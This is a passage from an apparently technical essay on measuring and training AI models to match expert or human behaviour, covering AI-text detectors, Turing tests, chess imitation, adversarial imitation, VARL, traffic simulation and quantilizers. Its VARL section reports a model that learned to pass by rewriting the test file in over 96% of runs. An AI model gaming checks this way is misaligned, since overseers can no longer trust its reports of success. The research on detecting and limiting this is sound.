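| AI chosen for quality, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| AI passages flagged by a detector | 97% | 3% |

General readers were almost evenly split on style between the prompted models' passages and the human ones, with a win rate near 50%. Yet Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the AI passages and none of the human ones. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources was therefore at least 0.97. General readers also agreed little with one another on style. Their kappa was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for MFA readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

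After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the models' passages, and a second detector, GPTZero, flagged none. But the models' 74% win rate for style among MFA readers implies a TV of at least 0.24, so their passages did not match the human writers'. Even the lower end of the paper's confidence interval corresponds to a win rate of 68%. General-purpose detectors pick up familiar signs of AI writing, which fine-tuning had largely removed. Testing for a match would require training a new discriminator on the fine-tuned models' passages and the writers' own, as with the steered robot planners.

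Whether this mismatch is a failure depends on who counts as the expert. The fine-tuned models were trained on the famous authors' work, but readers compared their output with imitations by MFA writers. A model that perfectly matched Han Kang should beat most imitators on style, so its output should not match theirs. Testing whether a model has matched her requires comparing its output with passages of hers that were excluded from training, because a model could beat her imitators without matching her.

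Averages also hide differences between authors. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 83%. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning changed the style win rate by −12 to +67 percentage points, depending on the author.

### Turing tests with human judges

In a Turing test, people try to identify a human by conversation alone. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes an early online version in which each player chatted with one partner and guessed whether it was a person. Players were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% when it was a program. Either figure alone could be high because players favored that answer. Together they imply a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.73 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.33.

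Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, avoided this bias by having each interrogator talk to a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes, the interrogator said which was the human. They analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The table shows how often interrogators chose the program.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
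|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed the Turing test when given a persona, because interrogators could not reliably identify the human. The result for ELIZA supports this interpretation, since interrogators would have chosen ELIZA as the human about half of the time if they had been guessing.

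But passing the test is different from matching human conversation. If GPT-4.5 had talked exactly as the human participants did, interrogators would have chosen it in about 50% of games. They chose it in 185 of 254, more than seven standard errors above 50%. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the human 73% of the time. The interrogators detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, but they usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

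LLaMa's overall result of 56% is closer to 50%, but it combines two groups of judges. Undergraduates chose LLaMa 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance, while online participants chose it 65% of the time, more than chance would explain. The two studies also used different human witnesses, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the judges and how much from the witnesses.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting mode collapse. GPT-4.5 played the same persona in every game, a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture. The human participants presumably had a wider range of personalities. Each interrogator met the persona only once, so they could not notice the repetition. Reading ten conversations from each source together might have made the difference obvious.

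Judges can also look for the wrong clues. Jones and Bergen's interrogators used small talk in 61% of games, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the program's instructions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) estimates which linguistic features human and AI interrogators rely on, and whether those features point towards the correct answer. If they don't, a low identification rate may reflect the judges' poor choice of clues more than the text's similarity to human writing.

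### A Turing test with automatic judges

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced human judges with classifiers. They asked nine language models to reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. The main classifier, based on the small language model BERT, labelled held-out replies as human or AI.

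The models first received a description of each user's interests and style. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform, which implies a TV of at least 0.7. Pagan and colleagues then tried several ways of making the replies more realistic:

- Describing the user, instead of just asking for a reply, made little difference and sometimes made detection easier.
- Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points.
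- Adding relevant extracts from the user's past posts lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Fine-tuning on human replies had mixed effects. It helped some models that had been trained to follow instructions, but made several others easier to detect.

Models without instruction training were almost always the hardest to detect, with detection accuracy mostly between 75% and 85% using the best combination for each model. Instruction training may therefore make a model write less like people do online. Size made little difference, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no more convincing than the 8-billion-parameter one. The set-up could also have made the models easier to detect, because the researchers asked for one-sentence replies and word count was among the features that separated the sources.

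Pagan and colleagues also generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a second classifier scored as most human. This is best-of-n sampling with that score as the reward. This selection typically lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%.

Measured features helped explain the remaining differences. Giving the models examples of a user's writing largely corrected the number of hashtags and emojis on X, but differences in word length and hostile language persisted. The feature comparison did not always agree with the classifier. Before the improvements, Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect, yet they differed from people on more topics and emotions than most other models did. A model can therefore improve on one test and still differ clearly from people on another.

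The paper reports a trade-off in which replies that were harder to distinguish from human writing were less similar in meaning to the user's actual reply. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. But similarity could fall even if the models were becoming more like the users. Suppose a user answers half of all posts with a joke and half with an argument. A model that matches this behaviour will often joke where the user argued, which counts as an error when compared with the single recorded reply. A bland reply that resembles both might score higher. Comparing several human replies to the same post would show how much similarity to expect from a model that matched human behaviour perfectly.

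### Predicting a player's move

In chess, researchers can compare a model's choice with the move a person made in the same position. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model predicts the person's move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine models trained on games by players of different strengths. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to just over 52%, while the best result from the much stronger engines Stockfish and Leela was 46%.

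Maia's developers also found that searching through continuations, which is crucial to playing well, made the model worse at predicting human moves. Methods that increase reward can therefore reduce the match with human play. The choice of expert also matters, since the 46% figure came from a model trained on strong players (rated 1900) predicting the moves of weak ones (rated 1100).

Later models cover more of how people play. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's nine models with one, trained on 169 million games, and tests whether its predictions are consistent across skill levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which uses the full history of the game and models when players stop to think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over the original Maia, which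 doesn't show an advance over Maia-2 or Allie.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how closely a model matches the distribution of human moves. Suppose that players in some position choose three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Always predicting the most common move gives the highest possible average accuracy, 50%. A model that plays each move as often as people do picks the same move as a given player only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. A model that plays the moves with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% agrees with the player 47.5% of the time, so it looks more human although its play is much less varied.

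Scoring each model by the average log-probability it assigns to people's actual moves corrects this. The score is −1.03 for the matching model and −1.55 for the overconfident one. The difference of 0.52 is the forward KL between the players and the overconfident model. Ranking models by this score therefore ranks them by forward KL, even with only one human move per position.

Comparing features can reveal differences that both measures miss. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) examined whether Maia shares known human habits, such as overlooking backward moves. Maia seemed to have most of these habits, but it was no more reluctant than the engine Leela to move backwards. The study compared Maia with Leela, not with people, so even the habits it found might be stronger or weaker than in human games.

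### Why one expert answer is not enough

A single expert answer to each prompt can't show how much the expert's answers to that prompt vary. Suppose one expert chooses between A and B by flipping a coin. Another always gives the same answer to a given prompt, with A on half of the prompts and B on the rest in no recognisable pattern. One answer per prompt isn't enough to tell these experts apart. A model that chooses A or B with equal probability matches the first expert, but its total variation distance from the second is 0.5 on every prompt.

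Asking each expert the same question twice would tell them apart, because the coin-flipper would repeat an answer half of the time and the other expert always would. Without repeated answers, even the log-probability score can only rank models, because nobody knows what score a full match would get. Measuring a whole distribution takes much more data. Estimating the probability of a single choice to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers to one prompt.

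A model that fully matches the distribution of expert answers will agree with an expert as often as two experts agree with each other. This rate is often described as the ceiling for a model, but a model can exceed it. If experts answer a question "yes" 80% of the time, two of them agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always says "yes" agrees with them 80% of the time. A model that exceeds the experts' rate of agreement may therefore have left out the minority view.

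The same reasoning applies to model judges. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, reports 80.2% agreement between its model judge and human experts, and 79.6% between two experts. The difference is too small to interpret, but the result supports using the model to check answers against specific criteria. When choosing the better of two whole deliverables, GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader, which was based on GPT-5, was also less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

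## Training a model to fool the discriminator

The discriminators described so far test a model after training, but a discriminator can also supply the reward during training. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this method for agents that act step by step, such as simulated robots. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the model's, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The two steps alternate throughout training.

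For example, an expert might produce outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while a model produces A 80% of the time and C 20%. The best discriminator estimates the probability that an output came from the expert as 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 1/2 for C. If these probabilities are the model's reward, the model gets a higher reward by producing B instead of A, which moves it closer to the expert's distribution. A reward for quality would not encourage this change, because A and B are equally good.

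The method works only if the discriminator keeps training. If the discriminator were frozen, a model that always produces B would earn the highest reward, even though its TV distance from the expert is 0.6. With retraining, B's reward falls as the model produces it more often. Once the model matches the expert, every output earns 1/2 and no change to the model increases its reward.

This reward measures where the model currently differs from the expert, so it can be a poor guide to quality. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that the reward may not correspond to any true reward, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the expert's own behaviour need not maximise it. In the example, the expert would average 0.63 under the first discriminator, while a model that always produced B would average 1.

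With the best possible discriminator at every step, training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from the model and from the expert to an equal mixture of both. It is 0 for identical distributions, 0.69 for distributions with no overlap and 0.17 for the model above. Ho and Ermon point out that minimising it can reproduce an expert exactly. However, their full objective, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates, also rewards randomness, so the best model under it is usually somewhat more random than the expert.

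The divergence also applies to how often an agent takes each action in each state, not to whole runs. Adversarial imitation could therefore reach its optimum without matching the expert's plans, as in the earlier example of the robot and the two obstacles.

### VARL: correctness times likeness

For some tasks, a program called a verifier can check whether an output is correct, for example by running tests on a piece of code. But it can't tell whether the code looks like something a person would write. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). The reward for an output y to a prompt x is

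correct(y) × D(φ(y), x),

where correct(y) is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the human demonstrations.

The feature map φ determines what the discriminator receives from each output. For code, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the finished program. For stories, a language model replaces each story with a short description of its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. If two stories have the same description, VARL's discriminator can't distinguish them, so training doesn't push the model to produce them in the same proportions as human writers do. The method therefore aims to match the target distribution only on the chosen features.

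Incorrect outputs earn nothing, so the average reward is a product:

average reward = pass rate × affinity.

The affinity is the average of D over the model's correct outputs. Since the discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the verifier, its best possible estimate for features z is human(z)/(human(z) + model(z)), where model(z) is their frequency among the model's correct outputs. Substituting this gives

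affinity = Σ human(z) × model(z)/(human(z) + model(z)) = 1/2 − Δ/4,

Δ = Σ (human(z) − model(z))²/(human(z) + model(z)).

Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. The affinity therefore ranges from 1/2 down to 0. For the model that produces A 80% of the time and C 20%, Δ is 0.53 and the affinity is 0.37.

Damani and colleagues considered using other functions of D as the reward. The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), would minimise reverse KL, but its average is negative whenever the distributions differ. Giving more correct answers could then lower the model's score, because wrong answers earn 0. Two other functions avoid negative rewards, but they have no upper limit, which makes training noisier than with D, which always lies between 0 and 1.

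They also describe the product as making likeness secondary to correctness. This is true for a single output, since a wrong one scores zero however human it looks. But for the model as a whole, doubling the affinity raises the score as much as doubling the pass rate. A model that is right half of the time and matches the human features perfectly (an affinity of 0.5) scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A model that is always right but has an affinity of 0.25 gets the same score, although its TV from the human features is between 0.5 and 0.71.

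This trade-off matters when human-like outputs are harder to get right. Suppose people fix a bug only with small patches, and a model's patches work half the time while its complete rewrites always work. With the best discriminator, a model that only patches scores 0.25 and one that only rewrites scores 0, so VARL would favour the patching model even though it is wrong half the time.

### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed verifier

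Damani and colleagues compared VARL with three other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains directly on the demonstrations, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses only the verifier's reward, and a discriminator-only version leaves out the verifier.

The first task was to fix 500 faulty Python programs from programming contests. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VARL raised the share of fixes that passed every test from 50% to 65%, about as high as RLVR. RLVR tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The sizes of VARL's edits, measured in tokens inserted or deleted, closely matched those of the human fixes. SFT and discriminator-only training also produced small edits but did little for accuracy. If the human fixes work, a model that matched them would work too, so the discriminator had apparently learned what human edits look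 like but not whether an edit fixes the bug.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote stories in response to Reddit writing prompts. The verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one, and a different, stronger model judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below RLVR's.

The judge model, GPT-5.5, also labelled 200 stories from each source on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. For each feature, Damani and colleagues calculated the entropy, which measures variety, and the TV from the human stories, then averaged both over the 15 features. RLVR had the lowest entropy and the highest TV. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other source. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human proportions.

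The last task had a deliberately flawed verifier. A 3-billion-parameter model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could pass by changing the test. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated this way. When trained with RLVR, the model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a sound verifier. Cheating began to increase around step 30 of VARL training but soon fell back almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the discriminator had learned to recognise cheating as typical of the model.

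Multiplying the two rewards was important here because adding them let a cheating model keep the verifier's reward even if the discriminator assigned zero probability to its output being a demonstration. Adding and multiplying gave similar results on bug fixing.

A KL penalty was a poor substitute for the discriminator. On stories, a stronger penalty kept RLVR closer to human writing but limited its win rate. On the number task, cheating stayed above 96% at every β tested. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty applying to individual tokens instead of whole outputs, but the penalties may have been too weak. If the SFT model cheats 10% of the time, a model that always cheats, and in the same ways, has a KL of only log 10 = 2.3 from it. At the largest β, 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.023 from the reward, while passing the test adds 1.

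### Whether VARL matches the demonstrations

The experiments provide good evidence that a discriminator can preserve human features that ordinary reward training destroys. However, the outputs still differ from the demonstrations in ways that put a lower bound above zero on the total variation distance, which rules out a full match.

| Task | VARL | Demonstrations | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|
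| Bug fixing | 65% pass the tests | 100% pass | 0.35 |
| Stories | 22% win rate | 50% win rate | 0.28 |
| Number task | 1% cheat | 10% cheat | 0.09 |

These figures ignore sampling error and assume that every human fix passes its tests and that the judge saw the stories in random order.

In the number task, the mismatch is desirable because a model that matched the demonstrations perfectly would cheat 10% of the time. The flawed verifier accepts cheating, so that model would still earn the maximum reward if all the demonstrations pass. VARL may have cheated less because its discriminator kept training on earlier outputs. Half of the model outputs in each discriminator batch came from a random sample of the whole run so far, to keep the discriminator from forgetting old mistakes. This sample would have included cheating from around step 30, so the discriminator would have continued to associate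 cheating with the model.

The story features only partly test whether the distributions match, because the TV is an average over single features. Suppose half of the human stories are dark horror and half are light comedy. A model that combines tone and genre at random matches both features, but half of its stories are light horror or dark comedy, and its TV on the two features together is 0.5. The 15 features have more than a billion possible combinations, so 200 stories are far too few to compare the combinations by counting. A new discriminator that received all 15 labels could check for unusual combinations.

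Sampling error also inflates these distances. Two sets of 200 stories from the same source would typically have a TV of about 0.1 on a feature with eight equally common values. Comparing two sets of human stories from the same source would show how much of VARL's distance is due to chance.

The evaluation also reused some of the features that VARL had trained on. The discriminator received descriptions of tone, descriptive richness, coherence, originality and plot structure, which are all among the 15 labels. The instructions for those descriptions did not mention the narrator, the tense or the amount of dialogue, so a separate result for these three features would be better evidence that VARL's stories resemble human ones in ways that the training did not directly reward. Edit size has the same weakness, because the discriminator received both the faulty program and the fix.

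### Using a discriminator instead of a verifier

Many tasks, such as writing poetry, have expert examples but no verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained models on such tasks with a method called RARO. Its theoretical objective is to find the reward for which the reward-tilted distribution makes the expert's answers most probable. Each update raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, this would recover the reward described earlier, β times the log-ratio of expert to base.

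RARO uses a critic, a discriminator that receives the expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question. The critic tries to pick the expert's answer but can also declare a tie. The model gets a reward if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The researchers first tried a critic that judged one answer at a time, but as the model approached the expert, this critic could only guess, and its random judgments made training unstable.

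Ties make training more stable but can leave small differences uncorrected. If a tie earns the critic 0.6 and a correct choice earns 1, the critic earns more on average by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 60% sure. The model then gets the same reward for all such answers, even if they differ slightly from the expert's.

On a number puzzle, RARO scored 13.7 percentage points above the best comparison method without a verifier and did almost as well as training with one. Its lead over the best such method was 8.2 points on harder mathematics and 19.1 points in win rate against expert poems, with GPT-5 as the judge. VARL's discriminator-only version did not improve accuracy on bug fixing, perhaps because its discriminator only classified programs, whereas RARO's critic reasons before deciding and can compare the output with an expert answer. RARO's results measure the quality of its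 outputs, not whether their distribution matches that of the expert answers.

The expert can also be a proprietary model whose probabilities are unavailable. In adversarial distillation, a method from Ye and colleagues, a discriminator learns to recognise the proprietary model's answers, and a smaller model earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its answers as the proprietary model's. Damani and colleagues say that the discriminator replaces the verifier, but Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the method also uses an external verifier. If it does, a gain in accuracy may come from the verifier, so it is weaker evidence of what the smaller model learned from the discriminator.

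Fanconi and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained to tell expert text from model text tends to learn style instead of the quality of the reasoning. VARL's discriminator also had this problem, relying heavily on length when it received complete stories. This made the length of the model's stories fluctuate during training and lowered the win rate. Giving the discriminator descriptions instead of the stories made training more stable.

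Fanconi and colleagues change the labels so that style alone no longer separates positive examples from negative ones. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any model reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative examples are model reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors deliberately inserted. Both groups therefore contain text from both the expert and the model.

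Training with the resulting reward outperformed SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best version of the reward for each. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% with this reward and 70.1% with SFT. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings.

Fanconi and colleagues call their method verifier-free, but for mathematics, checking an answer against the expert's is much the same as using a verifier. The remedy also gives up on fully matching the expert. It counts correct reasoning in the model's own style as a positive example, so the reward no longer pushes the model towards the expert's style.

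### Why a new discriminator is needed

If the discriminator's accuracy is close to 50% after adversarial training, the model may match the expert, or it may have found outputs that this particular discriminator misjudges. Fanconi and colleagues observed training runs in which the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell, without a lasting increase in correct answers. They therefore treat an accuracy near 50% as meaningful only if correctness also improves. Even then, the model might reach the right answers in ways that the expert never would.

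VARL's discriminator would be a particularly poor final test because Damani and colleagues deliberately limited it. They gave it only selected features, trained it only on correct outputs and paused its training whenever its accuracy on the latest batch was 80% or more. These limits make its reward more useful during training but hide differences that an evaluator would want to find.

A better test uses expert outputs that were not used to train the model or the old discriminator. For the story experiment, an evaluator could set aside 5,000 of the 25,000 human training stories and their prompts before training. The trained model would then write a story for each of these prompts. A new discriminator could train on 4,000 of the resulting pairs and classify the 2,000 stories in the remaining pairs. An accuracy above about 51.8% would be significantly above chance at the 5% level. The discriminator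 should receive complete stories, and the evaluator should repeat the test for SFT and RLVR to see whether VARL's outputs are closer to human writing than theirs.

VARL changes the judge for the stories, much as Pagan and colleagues select replies with one classifier and test them with another. This precaution makes the rise in win rate more credible, but language models can share preferences, so human readers would be a more independent check.

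Any new test loses its independence if developers use its results to improve the model. If they retrain the model until the new discriminator's accuracy falls to 50%, they have in effect made that discriminator part of training. They would then need to test the model with another discriminator and more unused expert outputs before claiming a match.

### Realism scores as rewards in driving simulation

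Developers of self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic, which should behave like real traffic. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks simulators by a realism score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) and *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) both used this score as a reward, which made the measure of realism the training target.

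For each recorded scene, a simulator receives about one second of traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each feature, such as speed, the scoring program makes a histogram of each road user's simulated values and looks up the probability of the recorded values in that histogram. It takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over road users and moments, then combines the scores for ten features in a weighted average. Collisions and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.25, and the other eight features have a combined weight of 0.5.

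The score depends on a group of simulations, so it can reward variety, unlike a score for single outputs. Ahmadi and colleagues reward each simulation according to how much the group's score would fall without it. A simulation can therefore receive a higher reward by covering a real event that the others missed.

Even so, a simulator that matches the target distribution does not always score highest. Suppose a scene has one driver, who turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, and direction is the only feature. A simulator that matches the driver scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always turns left scores 0.60. With ten such drivers choosing independently, the geometric mean gives a very low score to a simulator that never turns right, and the highest-scoring simulator turns left 61% of the time. The score therefore favors a near match in busy scenes but too little variety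 in scenes with few road users.

Both groups also reported minADE, the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest of the simulated ones. Lower values are better. The two groups used different sets of scenes, so the table's figures are comparable only within each group.

| Training | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues: before reinforcement learning | 0.7804 | 1.302 |
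| Realism score as reward | 0.7830 | 1.315 |
| minADE as reward | 0.7801 | 1.320 |
| Pei and colleagues: supervised fine-tuning | 0.7734 | 1.398 |
| Supervised fine-tuning twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 |
| Supervised, then realism score as reward | 0.7740 | 1.422 |
| Supervised, then reward, then supervised | 0.7746 | 1.419 |

Ahmadi and colleagues found a small gain in realism, of more than five standard errors. The simulated paths moved slightly further from the recorded ones, as measured by minADE, which could mean that the simulations had become less varied. But minADE also worsened when it was itself the reward, so the realism score may not be the cause.

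The corresponding gain in Pei and colleagues' experiment was only 0.0006, on about 880 scenes. The errors that Ahmadi and colleagues report suggest that a score on so few scenes has a standard error of about 0.002, although comparing the same scenes before and after training would reduce the uncertainty. On the full leaderboard, Pei and colleagues' final model scored better than supervised fine-tuning on both measures, with realism rising from 0.7846 to 0.7858 and minADE falling from 1.307 to 1.289.

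About three-fifths of that realism gain came from the off-road feature. Real cars seldom leave the road, so fewer off-road simulations bring the simulator closer to real traffic in this respect. The speed score only fell from 0.3868 to 0.3867. The higher total is therefore mostly evidence that the simulator makes fewer obvious errors, and only weak evidence that its vehicles drive more like people in general.

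Comparisons between the best simulators are even less informative. Ahmadi and colleagues report a leading score of 0.7867, but they gave every model the maximum score for obeying traffic lights so that they could compare models from different years. Under the same assumption, Pei and colleagues' score of 0.7858 would also be 0.7867. Nobody knows what score a perfect match would earn, because each scene has only one recorded outcome. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is a proxy, and that scores may be levelling off because of its limitations, not because simulators are as realistic as possible.

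Both groups tested their simulators on new scenes, which can reveal memorisation of the training scenes but not overfitting to the metric. A discriminator trained afterwards to distinguish recorded from simulated traffic would be a more independent test. Researchers could also compare behaviour that the score doesn't measure directly, such as how large a gap drivers wait for before turning across oncoming traffic.

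## What a match to expert behaviour is needed for

Whether a guided model should match its target distribution depends on its use. A traffic simulator should reproduce drivers' mistakes, because a self-driving car has to cope with them, but the car itself should make as few mistakes as possible.

| Use | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Finding a proof that a proof checker accepts | Reward only |
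| Writing code with sound tests | Reward only |
| Doing an expert's work equally well on average | Mean-reward parity |
| Estimating how often an expert's work goes badly wrong | Reward-distribution match |
| Simulating a population's choices | Full match, at least on the choices studied |
| Sampling from a scientific posterior | Full match |
| Outperforming the expert | Higher reward, which rules out a match |
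| Being as safe as the expert | A limit on how much more often it does anything harmful |

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, so a model's attempts need not resemble a mathematician's. If a model finds one valid proof in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 waste only computing time. Variety still helps, because a model that keeps repeating a failed attempt will never succeed. Code need not resemble an expert's either if the tests cover everything the user wants. If the tests are unsound, reward is not enough, as in the VARL experiment with a flawed verifier.

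A model that simulates people needs to match how often they make each choice. Suppose that in an evacuation 70% of a town's residents would drive and 30% would need a bus. If nothing else is known about the residents, a model that always predicts "drive" is as accurate as possible about individual choices, but a planner who relied on it would order no buses.

A scientific posterior is the distribution of an unknown quantity given the data, and its spread matters as much as its centre. Suppose the correct posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a guided model counts the evidence twice, the standard deviation falls to 0.71. The model's best estimate is still correct, but an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time contains it only 83% of the time.

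A model that has to outperform the expert cannot also match the expert. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that when imitators do exceed people, it is typically by acting faster and more consistently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests changing the target to what people would produce under conditions that have not yet occurred. A model that matched this target could outperform anyone in the training data, but could not exceed what some conceivable person could do.

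However, matching an expert on each output does not limit what a whole system can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that language models learn from almost all written text, not from one person, and can also use fast search, software tools and copies of themselves. A thousand copies of a model that matches one programmer could do far more than that programmer.

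### The safety argument

The argument that a model is safe because it behaves like an expert has two premises:

1. The expert's behaviour is acceptably safe in the situations where the model will act.
2. The guided model stays close enough to the expert that it seldom does anything harmful that the expert seldom does.

The expert's safety record may not carry over to a model that works on a much larger scale. An expert who produces 50 outputs a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years produces 500,000. If one output in a million causes a disaster, most such experts will never cause one. A model that matches this expert perfectly but produces ten million outputs a day will cause about ten disasters a day.

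The record also covers only situations the expert has faced. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a reader worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A model with many copies and fast tools could encounter situations no person has experienced.

Even if the expert is safe, "close" needs a definition that limits harm. Total variation distance (TV) and discriminator accuracy do not provide one.

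### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method with a provable limit on harm. It ranks the outputs of a base distribution by expected reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best output the base can produce.

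Restricting the draw to the top fraction q multiplies the probabilities of the outputs there by 1/q and removes the rest. (An output at the cutoff may keep only part of its share.) For every output x, then,

quantilizer(x) ≤ base(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing over all outputs gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base.

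If the expert's outputs form the base distribution and one in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces a disastrous output at most once in 100,000. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance, because the bound holds for every cost function. It requires only that the density ratio quantilizer(x)/base(x) never exceeds 1/q.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can select an output only if that output appears among the n draws, so the output's probability is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore both multiply expected costs by at most 10. If no rewards tie, the quantilizer's output scores higher than 95% of the base's outputs on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on the density ratio achieves a higher expected reward than the quantilizer.

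LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But the selection step is easy to implement with a language model. A program can draw 1,000 outputs, score them and return one of the best 100 at random, which keeps the density ratio at or below 10. Finding a base distribution that is known to be safe is much harder.

The limit also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If a program quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1, the density ratio for the whole sequence can reach 10¹⁰. Quantilizing complete plans keeps the ratio at 10, but the program then has to score whole plans in advance. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases that quantilizers handle badly.

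### When the bound is worth having

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an output's true value into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part can only lower the true value, and lowers it by an average of 0.02 in the expert's demonstrations. If the expert's average score is 0.5, imitation guarantees a true value of 0.48. If quantilizing with q = 0.1 raises the average score to 0.9, the hidden loss is at most 0.2, so the guarantee rises to 0.7. With q = 0.01 and an average score of 0.95, the hidden loss could be as large as 2, so the guarantee falls to −1.05.

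The guarantee disappears if hidden benefits and losses can both be arbitrarily large, because an expert's hidden benefits might cancel equally large hidden losses while the top-scoring outputs include only the losses. Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee in this case. In *When to use quantilization*, he suggests that this case best describes fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions can have complicated later effects. This is the strongest theoretical reason to want a full match for safety, but no trained model matches exactly, and under these assumptions even a tiny mismatch could be arbitrarily harmful.

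Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forwards. Agents that maximised the score exploited it and performed badly in all three, while the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games, which is very little to learn from. Carey's quantilizers were also networks trained on the selected demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the bound covers.

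### A disaster that discriminators miss

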